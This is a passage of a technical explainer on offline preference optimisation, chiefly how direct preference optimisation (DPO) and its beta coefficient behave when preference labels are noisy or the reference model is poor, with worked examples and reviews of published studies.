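# Exploration and exploitation in offline preference optimisation with noisy data

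## What is offline preference optimisation, and how do errors enter its data?

Offline preference optimisation trains a language model on a fixed set of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a record of which response an annotator chose. The annotator may be a crowd worker, a domain expert or another AI model. Training raises the probability of the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones. The method is called "offline" because the model produces no new responses for anyone to judge during training.

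To make a chatbot, developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses. Preference optimisation comes next and uses comparisons between responses, which are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Developers freeze the fine-tuned model as the reference model and train a copy of it, called the policy. This term comes from reinforcement learning, and here it means the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

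Some of the recorded choices are wrong, and the data don't show which ones. A training method must therefore set how closely the policy follows each label. It must also set how far the policy may move from the responses in the data, because the labels carry little information about other responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which most other work in this literature modifies, sets both through one short formula.

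### Rewards behind the choices

Most methods assume that every response has a reward, a number that stands for its quality and that nobody observes directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects rewards to choices. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

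If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3 it has a 95% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities. Under this model, annotators choose the lower-reward response 27% of the time at a gap of 1 even if they make no mistakes, which makes errors harder to count.

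Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using such comparisons, fits a separate reward model to them and then trains the policy to produce responses that score highly. The policy needs a restraint while this happens. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, it could otherwise drift to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

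$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second expression is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It equals zero when the policy matches the reference model, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

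This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put that into the objective and it becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when the policy equals $\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy.

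The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of its reward over β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference model and estimated rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 1, the second response's weight is 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 and the first's is 0.9, so the second response's probability is 0.27/1.17, or about 23%. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is e² and the probability rises to 45%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability is over 99.9%.

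The jump occurs because β scales the penalty. Moving all the probability to the second response would raise the expected reward by 0.9 and the KL divergence by 2.3. The penalty would therefore rise by 2.3 at β = 1, far more than the gain in reward, but by only 0.23 at β = 0.1.

Now suppose the estimate is based on a flipped label, and the true reward is 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. The formula doesn't use the true rewards, so it gives the same policy, but the value of that policy changes.

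| | Probability of second response | True expected reward if the label was right | True expected reward if the label was flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| β = 1 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.5 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |

The reference model was already right nine times in ten, and training on the flipped label at β = 0.1 removes nearly all of that accuracy. The gain from a correct label and the loss from a flipped one are the same size at every β, because the example is symmetric. Both are larger when β is low.

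### The DPO loss

RLHF has to train two models and sample repeatedly from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both by reading the closed-form solution backwards. Every reward has a best policy, so a policy also implies a reward, the one for which it would be best:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains defines the implicit reward of a response under the policy being trained,

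$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model, and a negative one if training has made it less so.

For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the margin is the difference between their implicit rewards, $m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the policy thus gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(m). DPO picks the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average over the dataset of

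$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

The KL penalty still acts implicitly, through the reference model inside the margin, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. β sets how much the log-probabilities must change to match a given difference in reward. In the two-response example, the best policy has a margin of exactly 1 in favour of the second response, whatever β is. But to reach that margin, the odds of the second response against the first must grow 2.7-fold when β is 1 and 22,000-fold when β is 0.1.

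How hard each pair pulls on the policy follows from the gradient. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the frozen reference model drops out of the rest, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\; \sigma(-m)\; \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. Once the policy fits a pair to a margin of 3, the weight falls to 0.05. If the policy instead ranks a pair opposite to its label, with a margin of −3, the weight is 0.95.

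This weighting is sensible when the labels are correct, because it concentrates training on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the language model degenerate. But the weighting can do harm when a label is flipped. If the policy has learnt from the other data that the response labelled as rejected is better, the flipped pair has a negative margin and gets about twenty times the weight of a correct pair that the policy fits equally well. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the weighting aggressive and warn that it may amplify noise for this reason.

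Training on a pair with a single label also always pushes the margin higher, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. Other pairs and the limited number of training steps stop this growth.

Conflicting labels produce a finite optimum, and Liang and colleagues worked out where it lies when a share ε of labels is flipped at random. If the true preference probability is $P$, DPO with unlimited data learns $P + (1-2P)\,\varepsilon$, which is closer to one half. A true reward gap of 1 corresponds to $P$ = 0.73. With 20% of labels flipped, the learned probability is 0.64 and the learned gap shrinks to 0.57. With 40% flipped, the gap is 0.19. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, if the second response is truly better, its probability would be 97% with 20% of labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped, instead of over 99.9%. As long as fewer than half the labels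 are flipped, the learned ranking is still correct, but the policy favours the better response too weakly. This holds only where many labels bear on the same judgement. The last column of the table shows what happens for a rare kind of prompt with only one pair, whose label is flipped.

### Kinds of error

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) divides noise into two kinds. Pointwise noise means low-quality responses, such as irrelevant or incoherent text, whether or not the annotator ranked them correctly. Pairwise noise means wrong rankings, where the dataset marks the worse response as the chosen one.

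Preference data can contain a lot of pointwise noise even when annotators label it honestly. One example is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), a standard test bed with about 170,000 dialogues. For its "harmless" portion, crowd workers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then identified the more harmful of two responses, judging only harm. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the responses preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by printing symbols or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but preferred because the alternative was worse.

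Those labels could all be correct, but bad winners still affect training. DPO raises the probability of winners relative to losers, and developers who lack a suitable reference model commonly make one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, so the bad winners also shape the reference model directly. A safety dataset from Peking University has a similar problem. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed that some of its preferred answers were tagged "unsafe". After requiring the preferred answer to be safe, they kept about 105,000 of 297,000 comparisons.

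Wrong rankings have different causes. The simplest model is the random flip, in which every label has the same chance of being reversed, regardless of the prompt or the responses. It is a good model of an annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong button. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses it with a flip rate ε below one half, and most methods designed to resist noise assume something similar.

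Systematic errors depend on the content of the responses or how they are presented. When Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, its verdict sometimes changed after they swapped the order of the two responses. They counted those cases as ties, but a dataset built from single verdicts would have recorded them as preferences. Annotators may also favour longer answers regardless of merit. More data makes up for the signal lost to random flips, but it only makes the model learn the bias towards length more precisely.

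Annotators with different values or needs can also rank two responses differently without either being mistaken. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each response a single reward, so it represents a divided population as a small reward gap. This kind of disagreement cannot be distinguished from labelling errors using the labels alone. If everyone prefers response A and 30% of the labels are flipped, 70% of the labels favour A, the same share as when 70% of people prefer A and every label is accurate. A method that corrects the labels in the first case will erase the minority's view in the second. Liang and colleagues recognise some of this danger in their own noise-resistant loss, whose optimum gives all the probability to the majority side. They keep a small share of the ordinary DPO loss in the mixture, partly to avoid discrimination against minorities.

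In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used simulated annotators to test whether the kind of error matters for the trained model. They trained a large reward model on each of two datasets, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and the helpful part of HH, and treated its scores as the true scores. A much smaller model, with 770 million parameters, wrote pairs of responses, and three kinds of simulated annotator ranked them. The first flipped the correct ranking at random. The second chose according to a Bradley-Terry formula, so it erred mostly on close calls. The third ranked responses by the true score plus random error, to imitate an imperfect reward model. After DPO training at β = 0.5, they measured how often the policy's response had a higher true score than the reference model's.

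The three simulated annotators did about equal damage at equal error rates. Raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% error and did harm at 50%, which fits the arithmetic above, where the ranking stays correct until half the labels are flipped. But none of the annotators had a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses, so the finding that only the error rate matters does not extend to systematic errors, which are probably more worrying.

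### How common are errors?

Papers most often quote a figure of 20 to 40%. It comes from Gao and colleagues, who collected rates from six earlier papers. Liang and colleagues give the same range, but they cite Gao and colleagues and those same six papers, so their figure is not independent evidence.

Only one of the collected rates is for human annotators. A 2023 paper by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues gives a rate of 19 to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, which is a set of questions for evaluating chatbots, not a training dataset. The other rates are for AI annotators and reward models from 2023 and early 2024, and current models may well do better. Rates for AI annotators range from 15–34% on MT-Bench to about 41% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data, with 22% on TL;DR. Rates for reward models range from 21% on TL;DR to about 37% on Meta's data. A reward model's rate is usually the share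 of held-out human labels that it fails to predict, so mistakes in those labels count against the model.

Even the human figure does not translate directly into a flip rate. Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with the true ranking, and the Bradley-Terry model produces a lot of disagreement even when no labels are flipped. In their simulation, the Bradley-Terry annotator disagreed with the true score on 20% of TL;DR pairs when its randomness parameter was set to 0.9, and on 25% when it was set to 1.25. On the HH data, the settings for 25% and 30% were 0.75 and 1.06. A setting of 1 gives the plain Bradley-Terry formula. If the scores are on the right scale for that formula, an annotator whose labels are never flipped would still show "noise" of a little over 20% on TL;DR and nearly 30% on HH. The flip rate ε in Chowdhury and colleagues' model is in addition to this randomness,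 so someone who reads "20 to 40% noise" and sets ε to 0.3 is probably overcorrecting, perhaps by a lot.

The other common figure, over 25% for HH, has weaker support. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) says the dataset "reportedly" contains that much inconsistent feedback, citing Shen and colleagues, Chehbouni and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues. Shen and colleagues used HH in their experiments but report no error rate for it. Chehbouni and colleagues graded the winning responses and deliberately did not question the crowd workers' idea of harmlessness, so their percentages measure response quality, not the rate of flipped labels.

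Wu and colleagues infer that the original HH data contain some errors, because their noise-resistant loss beat ordinary DPO on HH even when they had flipped no labels. The inference is reasonable, but the loss could have done better for other reasons, and the result does not give an error rate. Among the figures that Gao and colleagues collected, the closest match is about 28 to 30% for HH, but it describes AI annotators. Fujisawa and colleagues also estimate roughly 25% using their own detection method, but this figure depends on the method's assumptions.

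There is good evidence that preference labels are often unreliable, but no particular estimate of the flip rate in a training set is well supported. Separating annotators' mistakes from close calls and real differences of opinion would require carefully relabelling a sample of pairs, with several annotators for each.

### Exploration and exploitation in a bandit problem

A learner that could test its beliefs would depend less on such estimates. The standard model of learning by testing is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces several machines with unknown odds, pulls one lever at a time, and sees only what that machine pays. Exploitation means pulling the lever with the best record so far, while exploration means pulling another to learn more about it, at the risk of a smaller payout now.

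Suppose machine A has paid 6 times in 10 pulls and machine B has failed on its only pull. Exploitation means choosing A, but one failure is weak evidence. If B actually pays 80% of the time, a player who never returns to it will never find out. Exploration is worth giving up some pulls on A because the player sees the results and can use them to correct the estimate for B.

Preference learning has its own version, the dueling bandit, in which the learner proposes two options and observes which one wins. Rafailov and colleagues note that labels arrive during learning in a dueling bandit, whereas DPO usually works from a fixed batch. In the example of the flipped label at β = 0.1, a bandit learner that moved nearly all its probability to the second response would soon observe that response losing and move back. An offline learner that made the same move would get no feedback on it and would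 train on the same flipped label again in the next pass. Papers on offline training still use the terms exploration and exploitation, but they differ on which choices count as which.

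## What does exploration mean without new data, and which way should β move with noise?

The clearest conflict is over how β balances exploitation and exploration. Chowdhury and colleagues write that as β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, which they call exploitation. As β grows without limit, the best policy becomes the reference model, which they call exploration. Wu and colleagues describe β the other way round, saying that a smaller β widens the search for a better policy and a larger β means relying on the reference model.

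Both descriptions fit the two-response example, in which the reference model gives the responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, and their estimated rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the second response a probability above 99.9%. In a bandit problem, that would be exploitation, because the second response has the higher estimated reward. But the policy has also moved far towards a response the reference model seldom produced, and in that sense it has searched further.

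Chowdhury and colleagues' usage suits a learner that starts by choosing at random and sees the result of each choice. An offline policy does neither. Its reference model is usually far from random, so a large β doesn't guarantee variety. In the example, the policy is most varied at β ≈ 0.46, where each response has a 50% chance, and becomes less varied as β rises further. Variety also brings no information, because nobody labels what the policy produces. Wu and colleagues have in mind a search through possible policies during training, which brings no new information about rewards either.

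Separating trust in the labels from distance from the reference model makes the question clearer. Trust is how strongly a recorded choice changes the estimate of which response is better. Distance is how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, measured by the KL divergence. The two can vary separately. Whether a loss treats every label as correct or allows for 20% of them being wrong, the policy can stay close to the reference model or move far from it. β mainly sets the distance, and it affects trust indirectly by limiting how far any label can move the policy.

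Without new data, "exploitation" can mean fitting the policy closely to what the labels favour. "Offline exploration" can mean moving probability towards responses or rankings that the labels don't directly support. A small β can produce both at once, because a language model generalises from the labelled pairs to responses that nobody compared.

### Wu and colleagues' account of β

Wu and colleagues start from a limit on the distance instead of a penalty:

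$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \eta.$$

The policies that satisfy the limit form a "ball" of radius η around the reference model. The argument is that good policies lie farther from a reference model fine-tuned on poor responses, so the ball must be larger to include them.

To solve the problem, let $L(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which the policy changes each response's probability. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces each constraint with a price. Here β is the price of divergence, and α enforces the rule that probabilities add up to one:

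$$\min_{\beta \ge 0,\,\alpha}\; \max_{L}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\,rL\,] \;-\; \beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\,L\log L - L + 1\,] - \eta\big) \;+\; \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L] - 1\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $L(y)$ to zero gives $L = e^{(r+\alpha)/\beta}$. Because $L$ must average one under the reference model, $\alpha = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. This is the same policy that the penalised objective gave. The difference is that β is no longer a free choice, because it must now minimise

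$$\beta\eta + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, the second term is close to the average reward plus $\mathrm{Var}(r)/2\beta$, where the variance is taken over the reference model's responses. Minimising $\beta\eta + \mathrm{Var}(r)/2\beta$ then gives

$$\beta^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\eta}}.$$

With a variance of 1, radii of 0.5, 2 and 8 give β* = 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Each fourfold increase in the radius halves β*.

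Wu and colleagues state this formula as an equality and credit it to *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Faury, Tanielian and colleagues, 2019), which gives it only as an approximation. It is exact if rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference model, but it can be very inaccurate otherwise. In the two-response example the variance is 0.09, so a radius of 0.5 gives β* = 0.30. At that β the policy's divergence is 1.2, more than twice the limit, and the β that meets the limit is 0.46. The formula still gives the right direction, since a larger radius never requires a larger β.

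However, the formula has no term for noise. The developer picks η, and the claim that a worse reference model needs a larger η is a separate assumption. Poor responses could also change the variance. If they raised it from 1 to 4 while the required η rose from 0.5 to 2, β* would stay at 1. The case for lowering β therefore depends on experiments.

Wu and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, GPT-2-large, a small 2019 language model, learnt to write positive film reviews from the IMDB dataset, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They degraded the reference model by adding to its supervised data text from GPT-2-large before any fine-tuning, but kept the preference pairs the same. At β = 0.1, the policy with the cleaner reference model achieved clearly higher reward at the same divergence, until the two policies' rewards converged at a divergence of about 10. When all the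 supervised data were low-quality, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1.

In the other experiment, which used the HH dialogues, Wu and colleagues replaced a share of the chosen responses in the supervised stage with the rejected ones, and again left the preference pairs unchanged. The β that gave the highest win rate fell as that share rose.

These results are good evidence that a worse reference model needs a smaller β, at least for small models on two datasets. They don't show what to do about wrong labels, because the noise didn't affect the preference pairs. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the IMDB pairs, lowering β didn't restore DPO's clean-label performance. They handled the noise with a separate parameter, β′, which reweights the pairs.

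### Is DPO a worst-case method?

From the same derivation, Wu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that DPO already performs distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). DRO minimises the loss under the worst data distribution within a set distance of the observed one. A learner picks the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an imagined adversary picks the distribution to raise it.

Faury and colleagues' method has both players, an adversary and a learner. They wanted to improve a system, such as one that places advertisements, using only the logs of an earlier version. The adversary weights the logged examples in proportion to $e^{\text{cost}/\gamma}$, where γ sets how sharply the weight shifts towards the examples with the highest cost. The learner tries to keep the cost low under those weights. If the radius is suitable and there are enough data, the worst-case cost of a given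 policy is an upper bound on its true cost with high probability.

In Wu and colleagues' objective, the distribution inside the ball is the policy itself, which the learner picks to maximise reward, so there is no adversary. The weights $e^{r/\beta}$ favour the responses that look best, whereas Faury and colleagues' weights favour the examples that look worst. The formula for β carries over because the two problems share their algebra, but it comes without the guarantee.

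In an appendix, Wu and colleagues trace DPO back to RLHF, where fitting the reward model minimises a loss and training the policy maximises a reward. They argue that these two steps together make up the min and the max of DRO. But in DRO the min and the max act on the same quantity, whereas the policy step in RLHF does not raise the loss that the reward step lowers. It maximises the estimated rewards without allowing for errors in them, so if the estimate is too high for some response that the policy can reach, the policy will move towards that response.

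A KL penalty does have a true worst-case reading, which Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out for reinforcement learning. They show that the penalised objective equals the expected reward after an adversary has altered the rewards. In DPO's notation (their β is the inverse of DPO's), the adversary may subtract an amount $\Delta(y)$ from the reward of each response as long as

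$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1.$$

The most damaging choice is $\Delta(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which is the same expression as DPO's implicit reward. Under every alteration that meets the condition, the policy's expected reward is at least the value of the penalised objective. A larger β permits larger alterations, so the guarantee covers more errors.

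In the two-response example with the flipped label, the estimated rewards are 0 and 1 but the true ones are 1 and 0, so $\Delta$ is −1 for the first response and 1 for the second. At β = 1 the sum is 0.9e⁻¹ + 0.1e ≈ 0.60, which meets the condition. The policy is guaranteed a true reward of at least 0.16 and gets 0.77. At β = 0.5 the sum is 0.86, the guarantee is 0.25 and the policy gets 0.55. The guarantee no longer applies below β ≈ 0.46. At β = 0.1 the sum is about 2,200 and the policy gets less than 0.001.

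So in the reading that actually has an adversary, a larger β makes the policy more robust to wrong rewards, whereas Wu and colleagues conclude that a smaller β makes DPO more stable on uncertain data. A large β protects the policy by keeping it close to the reference model. This doesn't help when the reference model itself is bad, so the experiments with degraded reference models don't contradict the case for a larger β when the rewards are wrong.

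### When the reference model, the labels or both are bad

The two-response example, with a single label favouring the second response, can show both effects. Suppose the reference model's probabilities are accurate, so that in cases like this the first response is better nine times in ten, and suppose 20% of labels are flipped. The odds that the second response is better are then 0.1 × 0.8 to 0.9 × 0.2, a probability of 31%. If the policy should give each response the probability that it is the better one, and the estimated reward gap is 1, the right β is 0.72. For an accurate reference model the general rule is

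$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)},$$

which rises with the flip rate ε.

Now suppose the reference model still gives 90% to the first response, but that response is better only six times in ten. Given the same label, the second response is better with a probability of 73%. The policy has to move much farther to get from 10% to 73%, and the right β is 0.31.

| Flip rate | β if the first response is better 90% of the time | β if it is better 60% of the time |
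|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.46 |

β should be higher when labels are unreliable and lower when the reference model is overconfident. These effects partly cancel when both faults occur, so the value for bad labels and a bad reference model, 0.46, isn't far from the 0.34 for a good reference model with few flipped labels. But the resulting policies differ greatly in quality. With both faults, each response is equally likely to be the better one, so no β can do better than choosing at random.

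This is a problem for Wu and colleagues' description of β as a "noise reflector", meaning that its best value indicates how noisy the reference model is. The description holds only if the labels are about equally reliable in every case. A developer who finds that a middling β works best can't tell whether the data are clean or contain both kinds of noise.

Both faults are likely to occur together, because a reference model fine-tuned on the chosen responses learns from the same flipped labels that later distort DPO training. In their HH experiment, Wu and colleagues swapped rejected responses into the supervised stage, just as flipped labels would, but ran DPO on the original pairs, so they reproduced only the damage to the reference model.

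The table also assumes that only one label informs the judgement. With many labels, the argument for raising β weakens and can reverse, because random flips already shrink the reward gap that DPO learns, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Wu and colleagues saw something like this on IMDB, where the divergence grew more slowly over one pass through the data with 10% or 30% of pairs flipped.

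Raising β as well would discount the same labels twice. A developer would have to lower β to 0.057 at a flip rate of 20%, or to 0.019 at 40%, to recover the policy that clean labels would have produced at β = 0.1 for a true gap of 1. This correction is crude because the right value depends on the pair, and for a true gap of 3 at a flip rate of 20%, it is 0.041.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, reaches a similar conclusion for annotators whose choices are noisy in the Bradley-Terry sense. If they prefer a response with probability σ(gap/s), where s is the scale of their noise, and λ is the KL penalty that the developer wants, then the correct DPO coefficient is

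$$\beta = \lambda / s.$$

β should therefore be smaller when annotators are noisier, for the same λ. Setting s to 1, as is usual, hides the fact that β represents both the distance penalty and the reliability of the labels.

The right direction for β depends on how much evidence there is for each judgement. If a judgement has many labels and the noise is random, the main harm is that the policy moves too little, so β should be lower. If it has only one or two labels, the ranking itself is in doubt, and β should be higher to keep the policy closer to the reference model, provided that model is trustworthy. Real datasets contain both common and rare kinds of prompt, so a single β will be wrong for some of them. Some methods therefore set β separately for each batch or pair.

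Formal error bounds give little support to a general rule. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error in the learned parameters for a version of DPO that corrects for flips. With constants dropped, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. It blows up when β is very small or very large, and they conclude that β needs tuning. But the flip rate multiplies the bound by the same factor at every β, so the β that minimises it doesn't change with noise. Nor does the bound show which β gives the best responses, because it measures the error against the ideal policy for that same β, and at a large β even the ideal policy is hardly better than the reference model.

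Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study training that stops after a limited number of steps, as it does in practice. They prove that if the two kinds of example are well separated, the policy still ranks nearly all new pairs correctly at any flip rate up to a threshold just below one half. The gap between this threshold and one half is proportional to $\sqrt{\log N / N}$ for $N$ training examples, so it is about seven times smaller with 10,000 examples than with 100. The threshold doesn't depend on β, which only affects how many training steps the theorem covers. The result is consistent with random flips averaging out, but it covers only rankings, not how far the policy should move.

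### Experiments that vary β

Gao and colleagues trained on labels from their simulated annotators with different values of β, to test whether a stronger penalty would limit the damage from errors. It generally didn't, and on TL;DR it sometimes lowered the win rate, both with random flips and with errors concentrated on close comparisons. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting, also did significant harm.

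However, their setting favours a small β. The default of 0.5 was already high, and the reference model had written all the responses, four pairs for each of tens of thousands of prompts. With that many pairs, errors could average out, and the pairs covered the kinds of response the policy was likely to produce. A larger β might still help on rare prompts, where a few wrong labels can determine what the policy learns.

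More recent experiments on offline DPO mostly vary β without adding errors to the labels. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) reports the best results at β = 0.01. At 0.001 the policy strayed too far, and at 0.05 and 0.1 it learnt too little. *GAW-PO* (2026) finds that standard DPO works best in a narrow range near 0.02 and gets rapidly worse below it. With a modified loss that weights individual tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), results kept improving as β fell to 0.002. The suggested reason is that standard DPO also penalises the good tokens in rejected responses, and that a small β makes this worse. If so, some of the damage at small β comes from the loss and would occur even with perfect labels.

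Two other papers from 2026 study imperfect labels, but in online training, where the policy keeps producing new responses and receiving feedback on them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used an imperfect reward model to label responses during online DPO. Smaller values of β generally led to higher true ratings. The peak Elo rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the smallest value tested. This result may not carry over to a fixed dataset, where no new comparison can correct a policy that drifts towards a bad response.

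The other paper, *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), considers reinforcement learning on questions with some wrong answer keys. In its theory, the model tends to learn the right answers even to mislabelled questions if the share of wrong keys is below a threshold. A KL penalty changes that threshold by an amount proportional to β. Where the pull towards the reference model works against the right answers, a larger β lowers the threshold, so training tolerates fewer wrong keys.

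A practical problem also makes all these experiments harder to interpret. In theory a smaller β lets the policy move farther from the reference model, but Kruzhilov shows that in actual training it may not. The DPO gradient contains β as a factor, so a smaller β also makes each update smaller. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, using plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The final divergence rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, as the theory predicts, but at β = 0.0005 the policy hardly left the reference model.

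His explanation is that training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient falls below some small tolerance τ. Let Δ be the margin divided by β, which is the change in the log-odds between the two responses. Training then stops at

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big).$$

If β is below 2τ, training never gets started. The distance peaks when β is about 4.6τ, roughly 0.0028 in his experiment, and falls as β rises further. Optimisers that adapt the step size, such as AdamW, partly hide the effect, but he still found it with AdamW when β was very small.

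A poor result at a tiny β can therefore mean that the policy moved too far or barely moved, and we can tell which only by measuring the divergence. In the offline experiments, only Gao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues varied the flip rate, and neither group varied it together with the quality of the reference model. A proper test would vary both, retune the learning rate for each β, and report the divergence the policy reached.

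## How do corrected losses allow for labels that may be flipped?

β limits how far a label can move the policy, but DPO still treats the label as correct. A corrected loss builds the chance of a flip into the training target. The case for one is clearest when a pair has a single label, because DPO's target for that pair is then infinite.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this to the Bradley-Terry model. If all the labels for a pair favour one response, the reward gap that fits them best is infinite, and the best policy gives the other response zero probability. The KL penalty can't prevent this, because the formula for the best policy divides the reward by β, and an infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite.

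Labels can agree by chance. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour it in 51% of cases. A pair that appears once has only one label, so DPO pushes its estimated reward gap towards infinity whether the label is correct or flipped. In the two-response example, where the reference model gives the second response a probability of 10%, DPO would eventually raise that probability to 100% at both β = 1 and β = 0.1. The earlier figures for this example assumed an estimated reward gap of 1, but DPO doesn't limit the gap to 1.

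Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping training early helps. They also suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its reward gaps finite and the penalty effective. To isolate the effect, they trained policies to choose among three responses, with one label per pair and a consistent ranking. DPO converged to putting all its probability on the top response at every β they tried.

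### A finite target for every pair

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability of winning a comparison:

$$\max_{\pi}\; P(\pi \succ \mu) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

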